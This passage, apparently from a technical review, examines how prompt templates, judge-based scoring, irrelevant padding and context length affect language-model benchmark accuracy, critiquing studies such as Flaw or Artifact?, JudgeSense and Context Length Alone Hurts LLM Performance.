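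| Dataset | Conventional scorer | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models | Questions marked the same under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.304 | 0.919 | 0.955 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.421 | 0.736 | 0.939 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.154 | 0.505 | 0.896 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.593 | 0.866 | – | 66% |
| MATH | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.812 | 88% |

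The judge made rankings more consistent on every multiple-choice set, but the figures for all seven models exaggerate the improvement. If the three commercial models always took the top three places in the same order while the four open models changed places at random, the average correlation would be zero among the four but 0.82 among all seven. The 0.8121 on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of a stable ranking among the smaller models. On GPQA Diamond, the fair comparison is between 0.15 and 0.50, and even at 0.50 the rankings still change a good deal.

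On MATH, the extraction program did about as well as the judge. It finds the marked final answer, simplifies it symbolically and tests whether it equals the reference, so equivalent expressions count as correct even if they're written differently. Hua and colleagues conclude that well-designed rules can be as stable as a judge. I think that's right, although the prompt changes on MATH were also milder. The templates varied the solved examples and labels such as "Problem" and "Solution", but didn't ask for a different form of answer.

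### What a judge can hide

A judge makes mistakes too, and these can shrink real differences between templates. If it rejects a fraction $e$ of correct answers and accepts a fraction $f$ of incorrect ones, the measured difference between templates with true accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ is

$$(a_1 - a_2)(1 - e - f)$$

With both error rates at 5%, a 10-point difference becomes 9 points. Judge errors could reduce Gemma 2's standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.005 only if the judge were barely better than guessing. Its almost perfect agreement with human annotators on ARC-Challenge rules that out (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.98). On NarrativeQA the kappa was only 0.67, so the judge's results there are less reliable. The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for every template.

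A more serious problem is that stable accuracy can hide unstable answers. If a new template turns ten correct answers into errors and ten errors into correct answers, accuracy stays the same. By the human marks, 48% of GPQA Diamond questions had at least one correct and one incorrect answer among the 12 templates. Hua and colleagues take the human marks as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Some of these changes may belong to the noise floor, but the study reports no reruns of identical prompts that would show how many.

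Whether an unreadable answer counts as an error also depends on the purpose of the test. If another program has to read the model's output, a correct answer in the wrong form is a failure, and a judge that marks it correct will overstate how well the model works for that use.

### Judges and their own prompts

The judge is a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on the prompt's wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this on 25 judges and 880 items. Their benchmark replaces an April 2026 version whose data they withdrew. Among other faults, the old version always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

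Each judge marked every item under two wordings of the instruction. One might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The judge also received each wording a second time. The reported effect is the agreement rate between wordings minus the agreement rate between repeats.

If a judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, the expected effect for an item is

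$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(p_k^2 + q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

A judge that answers "yes" 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other has an effect of −0.04. Any difference between the two probabilities makes the effect negative, so showing that it is below zero proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested whether the average effect was below −0.02, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. They grouped judges by developer because models from one company are likely to share weaknesses.

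| Judge's task | Average effect of rewording | Loss clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | −0.057 | Yes |
| Choose the better of two responses | −0.045 | Not established |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −0.034 | Not established |

The averages leave out judges that gave the same judgment on fewer than 90% of repeats of a task, because rewording the prompt could not lower their agreement as much. For example, one DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings, so its effect was only −0.002 even though its ratings were inconsistent throughout.

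Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, which has more neighbouring ratings for an answer to shift between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the effect shrank to −0.074.

These results show that judge scoring is itself sensitive, but they don't overturn *Flaw or Artifact?*. The judge has no correct answer to compare with in any of the four tasks, which should make them harder than the matching task Hua and colleagues set. Hua and colleagues also kept the judging prompt fixed while they changed the templates, so a different judging prompt would probably have raised or lowered all the scores together. When they replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviations hardly changed for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own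 answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

### People given the same prompt changes

Some prompt changes may alter the question enough that a different answer is reasonable. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested this by giving people and five open models the same altered instructions. The people rated how offensive a text was or labelled its emotion. Each person saw only one version of the instructions per task, and ten people labelled each text under each version.

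The study compares the distributions of labels before and after a change using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. A program discarded unreadable model responses and drew new ones, so failed extraction could not count as a wrong answer. The models' labels still shifted. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels gave divergences from 0.18 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.48 for Mixtral 8x7B, while a trivial change of conjunction gave only 0.03 to 0.10.

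People's average divergence was higher than the models', at 0.32 against 0.22, but this doesn't show that people were more sensitive, because each text had only ten human labels against 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. How much the divergence varied between prompt changes is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the choice of change affected people's labels much less.

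Both people and models reacted to altered sets of labels, such as synonyms for the original emotions. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. Reversing the order still significantly shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelled labels still changed which emotions they chose. Misspelling the offensiveness labels or shuffling the emotion labels had no significant effect on people.

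A model that changes its answer when the labels change may therefore be reacting much as a person would. This defence is weaker for label order, and the study gives no support for extending it to the changes in separators and spaces discussed in the previous section.

### What remains of the earlier results

Scoring explains part of the largest format effects, particularly for small models when a program infers their answers from option probabilities. The earlier experiments already showed signs of this. A second scoring rule reversed the result of the stereotype example, and Batch Calibration reduced the spread on most models without changing the models.

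We don't know how much of FormatSpread's median spread came from scoring, because Hua and colleagues used different models, tasks and templates in *Flaw or Artifact?*. FormatSpread's 2023 prompts also included solved examples, which show the model what form its answer should take. The multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* had none, so answers may have differed more from the form the scorer expected.

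Individual answers still change, and larger models are still somewhat sensitive. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful change to the words, such as typing errors or extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Special characters around the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points on average for Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5, compared with 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

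They also divided the variation in correctness, $Y$, between the questions, $D$, and the versions of the prompt, $P$:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The second term captures changes that cancel out in the average accuracy. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly in every version of the prompt, and each of the others correctly in half the versions. Its accuracy could be 75% in every version, with a spread of zero, yet two-thirds of the variance would come from the prompt.

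Across the models that Romanou and colleagues tested, the prompt's share was as high as half. They ran each prompt only once, so this share includes the noise floor and is an upper bound. They also told the models to reply with a letter, so the models may have lost some points for correct choices written in a form that the scorer could not read.

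## Padding a problem with unrelated text

Padding adds text to a prompt without changing the problem, often making the prompt many times longer, whereas changing a separator or swapping a word barely affects its length. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) measured how padding affects accuracy on simple reasoning questions for GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. These models are all obsolete, so the scores don't show how current models perform. The design is still useful because it varies the kind of padding and the position of the problem as well as the length.

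### Two facts in a growing text

Every question in the test is true or false and depends on two facts, both of which the model needs. In one task, the facts compare people: Julie is younger than Julian, and Samantha is younger than Julie, so is Samantha younger than Julian? Another task places Ethan in John's living room, describes the room's marble floor, and asks whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. The remaining task adds a rule. If anyone big and good is tall, and Erin is furry and good, does it follow that Erin is tall? (It does not.)

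GPT-4 expanded each of the two facts into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and the researchers checked the results by hand. These key paragraphs stay the same in every version of a question. Padding brings the text to roughly 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens as counted by GPT-4's tokenizer, so the lengths differ somewhat for the Gemini and Mistral models. The 250-token version has almost no padding, while the key paragraphs make up about a twelfth of the 3,000-token version.

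| Padding | What it consists of | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The two key paragraphs, over and over in turn | Combine the two facts |
| Same task | Paragraphs from other questions, without the names in this one | Find the facts among similar ones and combine them |
| Books | A continuous passage from a book, with the key paragraphs between its sentences | Find the facts in unrelated prose and combine them |

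With irrelevant padding, the key paragraphs stood together at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or apart at random points.

### Accuracy by length and position

Average accuracy fell from 92% on the shortest texts to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost more than half their advantage over chance. Errors of reasoning do not explain the whole drop. As the text grew, some models more often replied that they did not have enough information, which counted as wrong, and some increasingly answered "False" whatever the question.

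Padding lowered accuracy wherever the key paragraphs were placed, with a clear drop beyond 500 tokens. Accuracy was often highest when they came last, and some models did worse when they were in the middle. Padding before the key paragraphs moves them further from the start of the prompt but leaves them close to the answer, while padding after them leaves their position unchanged but moves the answer much further away. Accuracy fell in both cases, so neither a later position nor a greater distance from the answer is necessary for the loss.

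Most models did even worse when the two paragraphs were separated, although Levy and colleagues did not separately test the effect of the gap's size. The accuracy for each position is based on 300 samples, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The evidence for the overall decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any small difference between positions.

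Asking for a chain of thought raised most models' accuracy by about the same amount at every length, so they still did much worse on long texts. Only GPT-4 benefited more as the text grew. For Gemini Pro, a chain of thought improved accuracy on short texts but reduced it on long ones. As texts got longer, most models more often gave the answer before the reasoning, too late for the reasoning to help. They also more often left a key fact out of the reasoning. The odds of a wrong answer were 3.6 times as high when the answer came first and 3.1 times as high when a fact was missing. These are correlations, though, and a long text could cause both the missing fact and the wrong answer.

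### Different padding of the same length

If Levy and colleagues had used only books, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of length. The copies make the text just as long, but the model doesn't have to search for the facts because they are everywhere. The loss with books therefore has two parts, like the gain from the developer's page of advice. One part is the loss that also occurs with copies. The rest comes from replacing the copies with book text of equal length, so length can't explain it.

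Levy and colleagues were surprised that accuracy fell even when the padding was copies, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with copies than with irrelevant text. The researchers had also expected text from books to do less harm than same-task paragraphs, because a story is easier to tell apart from the facts, but for most models the book text did more harm.

It isn't clear why, because the two kinds of padding differ in more than topic. The same-task paragraphs never mention the names in the question, so a model can find the key paragraphs by matching names. They are also self-contained, whereas key paragraphs placed in a book passage interrupt its story. An experimenter who used only one kind of padding would have measured a larger or smaller apparent effect of length, depending on which kind they chose.

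Repeating the facts doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Repeating a fact twelve times may help a model use it, which would hide some of the harm from a longer text. Whitespace and masked tokens come closer to adding length without content.

### Grammatical judgements after a long prefix

Unrelated padding made no detectable difference in an earlier experiment on grammar. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, gave GPT-2 and five of Meta's OPT models pairs of sentences that differed by a few words, such as "The keys to the shed are rusty" and "The keys to the shed is rusty" (an invented pair). They then put the same prefix $c$ before both sentences, making the input up to 1,000 tokens long. A model was correct if it gave the acceptable sentence $x$ a higher probability than the unacceptable one $x'$:

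$$\log p(x \mid c) > \log p(x' \mid c)$$

The table gives the results on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs.

| Prefix | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia | No significant effect of length |
| Acceptable sentences testing the same point of grammar | Up by 15 points or more |
| Acceptable sentences testing other points | Up by at most 5 points |
| Unacceptable sentences with the same kind of error | Down by 50 to 80 points |
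| Unacceptable sentences with other errors | Down by at most 20 points |

The Wikipedia text controls for length. A prefix of sentences like "The keys to the shed is rusty" pushed accuracy far below chance, while an equally long prefix from Wikipedia had very little effect, so the damage came from content. Longer prefixes of related sentences had larger effects, but Sinha and colleagues suggest that this was only because they contained more examples of the same construction. When they added adverbs and clauses to the prefix sentences, which made them longer and changed the positions of their words, the effects shrank only slightly.

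This doesn't contradict the decline that Levy and colleagues found. Everything needed to judge grammaticality is in the short sentence at the end. The test also compares the log-probabilities of two sentences after the same prefix, so any change the prefix makes equally to both cancels out. Padding could therefore disturb a model considerably without affecting the result. The null result shows that small models can still make this one kind of judgement after unrelated text.

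### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

A single irrelevant sentence can badly mislead a model if it looks relevant. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one such sentence before the question in each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence mentions that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. In one solution, the model used 10 months as the interval between bars of soap and, after a further mistake, arrived at $960.

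With a chain of thought, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy depended on what the sentence was about:

| Feature of the added sentence | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| On the same topic as the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Refers to a person in the problem, as in "Maria's neighbour" | 68.3% | 76.6% |
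| Has a number of similar size to those in the problem | 70.2% | 74.6% |

Sentences about a bus journey and a shoe size are similar in length, so length explains little of the 17.6-point gap between topics. Off-topic sentences still lowered scores by 14 points, but most of them named a person and gave a number, so they were hardly neutral. Selection may also have contributed, because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of those problems may have been solved by luck, and almost any change to the prompt would then lead to a wrong answer.

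Shi and colleagues also report that for only 6% of the problems, Codex was right with every version of the added sentence. This figure makes Codex look worse than it is, because each problem had 40 versions on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Text that looks relevant differs from neutral padding because the model has to determine whether the answer depends on it. School problems normally contain only the information needed to solve them, so using the neighbour's 10 months is an understandable mistake. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, even though this made the prompt longer.

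More recent models still make such mistakes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems with between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements. On problems that took five steps, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy on final answers fell less. Adding statements also lengthened the prompt, and the comparison did not include neutral text of the same length, so some of the decline may be due to length rather than distraction.

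In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of Bengali school problems, adding two irrelevant details lowered the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) includes a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tries to use the numbers in an irrelevant sentence, though one conversation can't show how often this happens.

### Padding and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, do far better on the true-or-false questions from 2024. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies on the 3,000-token versions of 82.0% for Phi-4, 90.8% for GPT-4o, 96.8% for o3-mini and 97.7% for Phi-4-reasoning. The two Phi models are the most useful comparison, because Phi-4-reasoning is Phi-4 with further training. All the models lost some accuracy as the text grew, but the placement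 of the key paragraphs did not affect the reasoning models. These questions may be too easy for them, since a score near 98% leaves little room to see any harm from padding.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) used a much harder test, with a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
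|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The small drop in Gemini's accuracy could be due to chance, but accuracy fell for all five models, and their reasoning became 14% to 51% shorter. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the problems 50 times each, accuracy dropped mostly on the problems of medium and high difficulty.

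With the plays added, Qwen3-32B mainly did less checking. On an easier set of problems, it reached its first candidate answer after 12% fewer tokens, but its reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. There is no sign that the plays misled the models as the neighbour's shampoo misled Codex. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the researchers found only brief remarks that the extra text was irrelevant.

One experiment tested whether the padding itself makes the model stop reasoning sooner. It cut the last 64 tokens from reasoning that the model had written with irrelevant context, then had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare as padding in the prompt. The model finished its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000. The problem and the reasoning so far were the same each time, so the padding made the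 model more likely to stop.

More checking recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers took the reasoning the model had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt and added an instruction at the end to check everything again. Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% without them. For Qwen3.5, removing the plays changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

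The effect on reasoning length also varied with the kind of context. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 16% fewer reasoning tokens after a passage of Shakespeare and 74% fewer after an earlier question in the same conversation. Its accuracy hardly changed in either case. The two contexts differed in content, layout and probably length, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the larger reduction.

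## Whitespace and masked tokens as length controls

Book passages, Shakespeare and repeated copies of the facts add content as well as length to a prompt, so any harm they do may come from either. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the text and keep the length. They replaced essays with blank spaces, then moved the spaces so that the problem stayed in one piece, and in another test masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. Accuracy fell in each case, and they concluded that length alone can hurt performance.

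In one of their examples, $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, and the model must find $x_3$. Without padding, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, then replied that it did not have the value of $x_2$.

### Splitting a problem in two

Each prompt starts with all the evidence the model needs, followed by the padding and then the question. Du and colleagues kept the evidence in one block at the start because earlier work suggests that models easily find information there.

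The experiments used four tasks. In variable sums, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Its evidence includes worked reasoning steps, so the model has less to work out than usual. For MMLU, the answer options come after the padding. HumanEval asks for a Python function that fits a description.

The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, which accept up to 128K and 32K tokens. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama's accuracy on variable sums fell from 96% to 11%, and Mistral's fell from 68% to 2%. Llama's accuracy had already dropped by 59 percentage points at 7,500 tokens.

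### Reciting the evidence

A model that cannot find the evidence will fail for that reason alone. To test for this, Du and colleagues reran the prompts, asking the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure.

Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% without padding to 39.0% with 30,000 tokens of essays, although it copied 97.0% of the problems exactly in both conditions. Copying failures on the other 3% can account for at most 3 of the 24.2 points lost.

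Retrieval was imperfect in other tests. On GSM8K with 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama's copying failure rate was 11%, nearly as large as its 12.3-point drop in accuracy. The share of MMLU problems that Mistral copied exactly fell from 97.4% to 68.5%. Some of these failures may be trivial, such as a changed comma. Du and colleagues report average retrieval and average accuracy separately, so we can't tell how accurate each model was on the problems it copied correctly.

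The test also measures what a model can do when told to copy. In the scored MMLU runs, the model had no such instruction and had to answer immediately with an option number. It may have been able to recite the evidence and still have used it too little when choosing.

### Four kinds of padding

The four conditions differ in what they add to the prompt besides length.

| Padding | Does it add meaningful text? | Does it add tokens the model can attend to? | Does it separate the evidence from the question? |
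|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spaces between evidence and question | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spaces before both | No | Yes | No |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | No | No | Yes |

The next table gives the accuracy lost at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces before | Masked between |
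|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 66–68% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64–71% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
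| Mistral, HumanEval | 35% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Du and colleagues ran every experiment once, but the column of unpadded scores gives some idea of the noise. Without padding, the four experiments should use nearly the same prompt, yet Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 70.6%, 70.0%, 64.2% and 64.5%. I wouldn't read much into a difference of five or six points between columns.

Although the results are noisy, spaces did less harm than essays in all eight rows, so part of the loss with essays came from their content. Moving the spaces in front of the evidence reduced the loss further on most tasks, which suggests that separating the evidence from the question also does harm.

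When the spaces came first and the evidence was next to the question, the models' scores still fell by 7 to 20 points, so the distance between evidence and question cannot be the cause. This is the paper's best support for the claim that length itself lowers scores, provided that a long run of spaces is a fair stand-in for length.

On all four tasks, Llama did at least slightly worse with masked padding than with visible spaces in the same place. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 19.6 points with masking, from 86.1% to 66.5%, compared with 7.0 points with spaces. This is surprising, because masking should have helped if the padding did harm only by drawing attention away from the evidence. (For HumanEval, the paper's text gives the loss with spaces as 19.4 points, but that is the MMLU loss with spaces in front and matches neither HumanEval figure in the paper's tables.)

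### The closed models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with spaces between the evidence and the question. These models lost much less accuracy on most tasks. The table compares accuracy without padding and with 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 100% → 100% | Unreliable | 100% → 100% |
| GSM8K | 87.8% → 80.8% | 95.3% → 89.3% | 83.2% → 89.4% |
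| MMLU | 82.4% → 81.4% | 82.2% → 14.6% | 81.9% → 78.0% |
| HumanEval | 68.3% → 65.2% | 90.2% → 85.4% | 86.0% → 84.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes on variable sums at any length, and Gemini improved on GSM8K at every length. Its largest gain was 8.6 points at 15,000 tokens, although the paper's text gives the length as 30,000.

A more serious error is that Claude's row for variable sums is identical to its row for HumanEval. The figures almost certainly belong to HumanEval, because 90.2% is 148 correct answers out of that benchmark's 164 problems. Every other variable-sums score in the paper is a whole percentage, as one would expect from a set of 100 problems. The paper therefore has no usable result for Claude on variable sums. The table also gives the model as Claude 3.5 and the text gives it as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is unclear which one the researchers tested.

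Claude's score of 14.6% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing, so a loss of reasoning ability probably doesn't fully explain it. Claude may have answered in a format the scoring program could not read, or declined to choose an option. Du and colleagues mention that the closed models sometimes refused to recite the evidence after a long input.

Some of these models may also have lost little accuracy because their tokenizers merge runs of spaces, which would make the prompt much shorter than 30,000 tokens.

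### What masking leaves in place

Llama and Mistral use rotary embeddings. For a query and a key that are $m$ tokens apart, the attention score has the form

$$S(m) = \mathrm{Re} \sum_n z_n\, e^{i m \omega_n}$$

Here $z_n$ depends on the vectors of the two tokens, and $\omega_n$ is the fixed speed at which one part of those vectors rotates.

If we put $L$ masked tokens between the evidence and the question, the evidence vectors stay the same because later text cannot affect them. Distances within the question also stay the same. The only change is that a question token that was $m$ positions after an evidence token is now $m + L$ positions after it, so the score between them changes from $S(m)$ to $S(m + L)$.

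The software can get the same result by deleting the padding and skipping $L$ position numbers. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking test this way and checked on a Llama model that it matched an explicit mask. A masked prompt of 30,000 tokens is therefore a short prompt with a gap in its numbering. The answer cannot draw on anything the model computes at the hidden positions, so the test shows nothing about the cost or benefit of computing over extra tokens. (Baherwani and colleagues use masks for a different purpose, to trace how helpful filler affects an answer.)

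This makes "length alone" a misleading name for what the masking test measures. If the same masked padding came before the entire prompt, every visible token would move by the same amount, the distances between them would stay the same, and a rotary model would give the same output apart from rounding. Length can affect such a model only by moving tokens apart or by giving it more tokens to attend to. The masked condition tests the effect of distance, while spaces in front of the problem mainly test the effect of extra tokens.

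Du and colleagues partly recognise this. They link the drop in performance under masking to a positional bias that models learn in training, and take their result as evidence that this bias does harm even without distracting text.

Two of them pursued the idea in a later paper. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show how distance alone can reverse a model's preference between two tokens. Let $S_+$ be the score of the token that the query prefers at distance zero, and $S_-$ the score of another token. The preference reverses at any distance where

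$$D(m) = S_+(m) - S_-(m) < 0$$

As an invented example, suppose a relevant token's score is $3\cos m$, where $m$ is its distance in tokens, and an irrelevant token's score is always 1. At distance zero, the relevant token scores 3 and gets more attention. At a distance of three tokens, it scores −2.97 and the irrelevant token gets more. A real score is the sum of many components, most of which rotate more slowly than this. In a typical model with a window of 32,768 tokens, the fastest component makes over 5,200 full turns across the window and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one.

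Wu and colleagues found signs that these reversals are the main cause of lost accuracy on reasoning tasks. They raised accuracy by as much as 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B by rescaling the fast components, without retraining. Those are the best gains among 49 task settings, so a typical gain may be much smaller. But accuracy rose without removing any text from the prompt, which is good evidence that part of the loss on long inputs comes from how the model represents position.

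Llama's masked results on variable sums fit this account. Its accuracy rose from 27% with 26,250 masked tokens to 47% with 30,000, which should not happen if greater distance always made the task harder. Some of the rise may be chance, since each figure comes from one run on what appears to be 100 problems.

### Visible text as a control

Liu ran a masking test on different models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and also found a substantial loss. With 30,000 masked tokens, their accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell by 11 to 18 points. Liu then added a condition that Du and colleagues did not test, in which the same filler stays visible.

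In Liu's retrieval task, a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" appears somewhere in the filler, and the model has to complete the code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. On Qwen2.5 1.5B with 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96–99% when the filler was visible and 48–54% when it was masked, so masking reduced accuracy more than the length it was meant to represent. Liu attributes the difference to the gap in position numbers, which never occurs in training.

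Content mattered far more than length here. When the filler was made of similar sentences with other codes, some for the same river, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Looking up a code is easy, however, and a model might copy it correctly while struggling to reason after the same filler. Liu's MMLU results for Qwen2.5 1.5B are therefore a closer comparison with the original experiment:

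| Padding to 4,096 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Visible spaces | 36.0% |

Spaces did more harm than random text, so they were not a neutral way to add length. They lowered the score by 23.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for neutral text of the same length. At 2,048 tokens, spaces had no such effect. Thousands of consecutive spaces may be so unlike ordinary text that they impair the model's performance, even though they contain no misleading information about the problem.

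This weakens the evidence from spaces in front of the problem, because some of that loss may be specific to spaces. The evidence still has some weight, since Liu used a smaller model and tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. We don't know how much of the loss at 30,000 masked tokens would also occur with visible neutral text, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

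There is some evidence that ordinary text lowers accuracy at greater lengths. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B questions with one useful passage among many others. Some of the others were related to the question but did not contain the answer, and the rest were random extracts from Wikipedia. In one experiment, they shortened the context from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by deleting only random passages, which left about 26,000 tokens of related passages in place. Accuracy rose almost as much as when they started with mostly related passages and deleted those instead.

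The unrelated text was therefore lowering accuracy, though its content may still have contributed to the drop. Gao and colleagues also tested what they describe as the pure effect of length by shortening the context while keeping the proportion of related passages fixed. Accuracy rose again, but this design also changes the amount of related text. When 20% of the context is related, cutting the context from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 reduces the related text from about 26,000 tokens to 5,000, which leaves fewer related passages to distract the model from the useful one.

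### Reciting before solving

If a model can copy the evidence in a long prompt but cannot use it, one remedy is to solve the problem in a new prompt. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant information, then removed the padding by giving it a second prompt with only the recited text and the question.

On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essay padding, Mistral's accuracy was 35.5% when it answered directly and 66.7% when it recited first. Reciting also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no padding, so not all of the benefit came from shortening the prompt.

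The gains for GPT-4o were smaller, at most 4.0 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. On the harder task, accuracy fell from 71.2% at 4,000 tokens to 63.2% at 128,000 when GPT-4o answered directly, and from 73.2% to 65.4% with recitation. Recitation raised accuracy by about two points at both lengths but barely reduced the decline.

RULER prompts are harder to shorten correctly because the model must decide which documents are relevant before copying them, and any document it leaves out is missing from the second prompt. Even where the remedy works well, it can't show that length was the problem, because it removes the irrelevant text, the distance and the extra tokens all at once.

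### Newer models and longer conversations

Masking requires access to a model's internal calculations, so outside researchers cannot try it on closed models such as GPT-5.5. Liu's replication used small, older open models. The evidence for more recent models comes from visible text.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on GSM8K problems placed in up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was other solved problems and the target problem came last, four recent flagship models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) scored 94–100% at every length. Each score is based on only 50 problems, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed, but none of the four showed the large losses that Llama and Mistral had.

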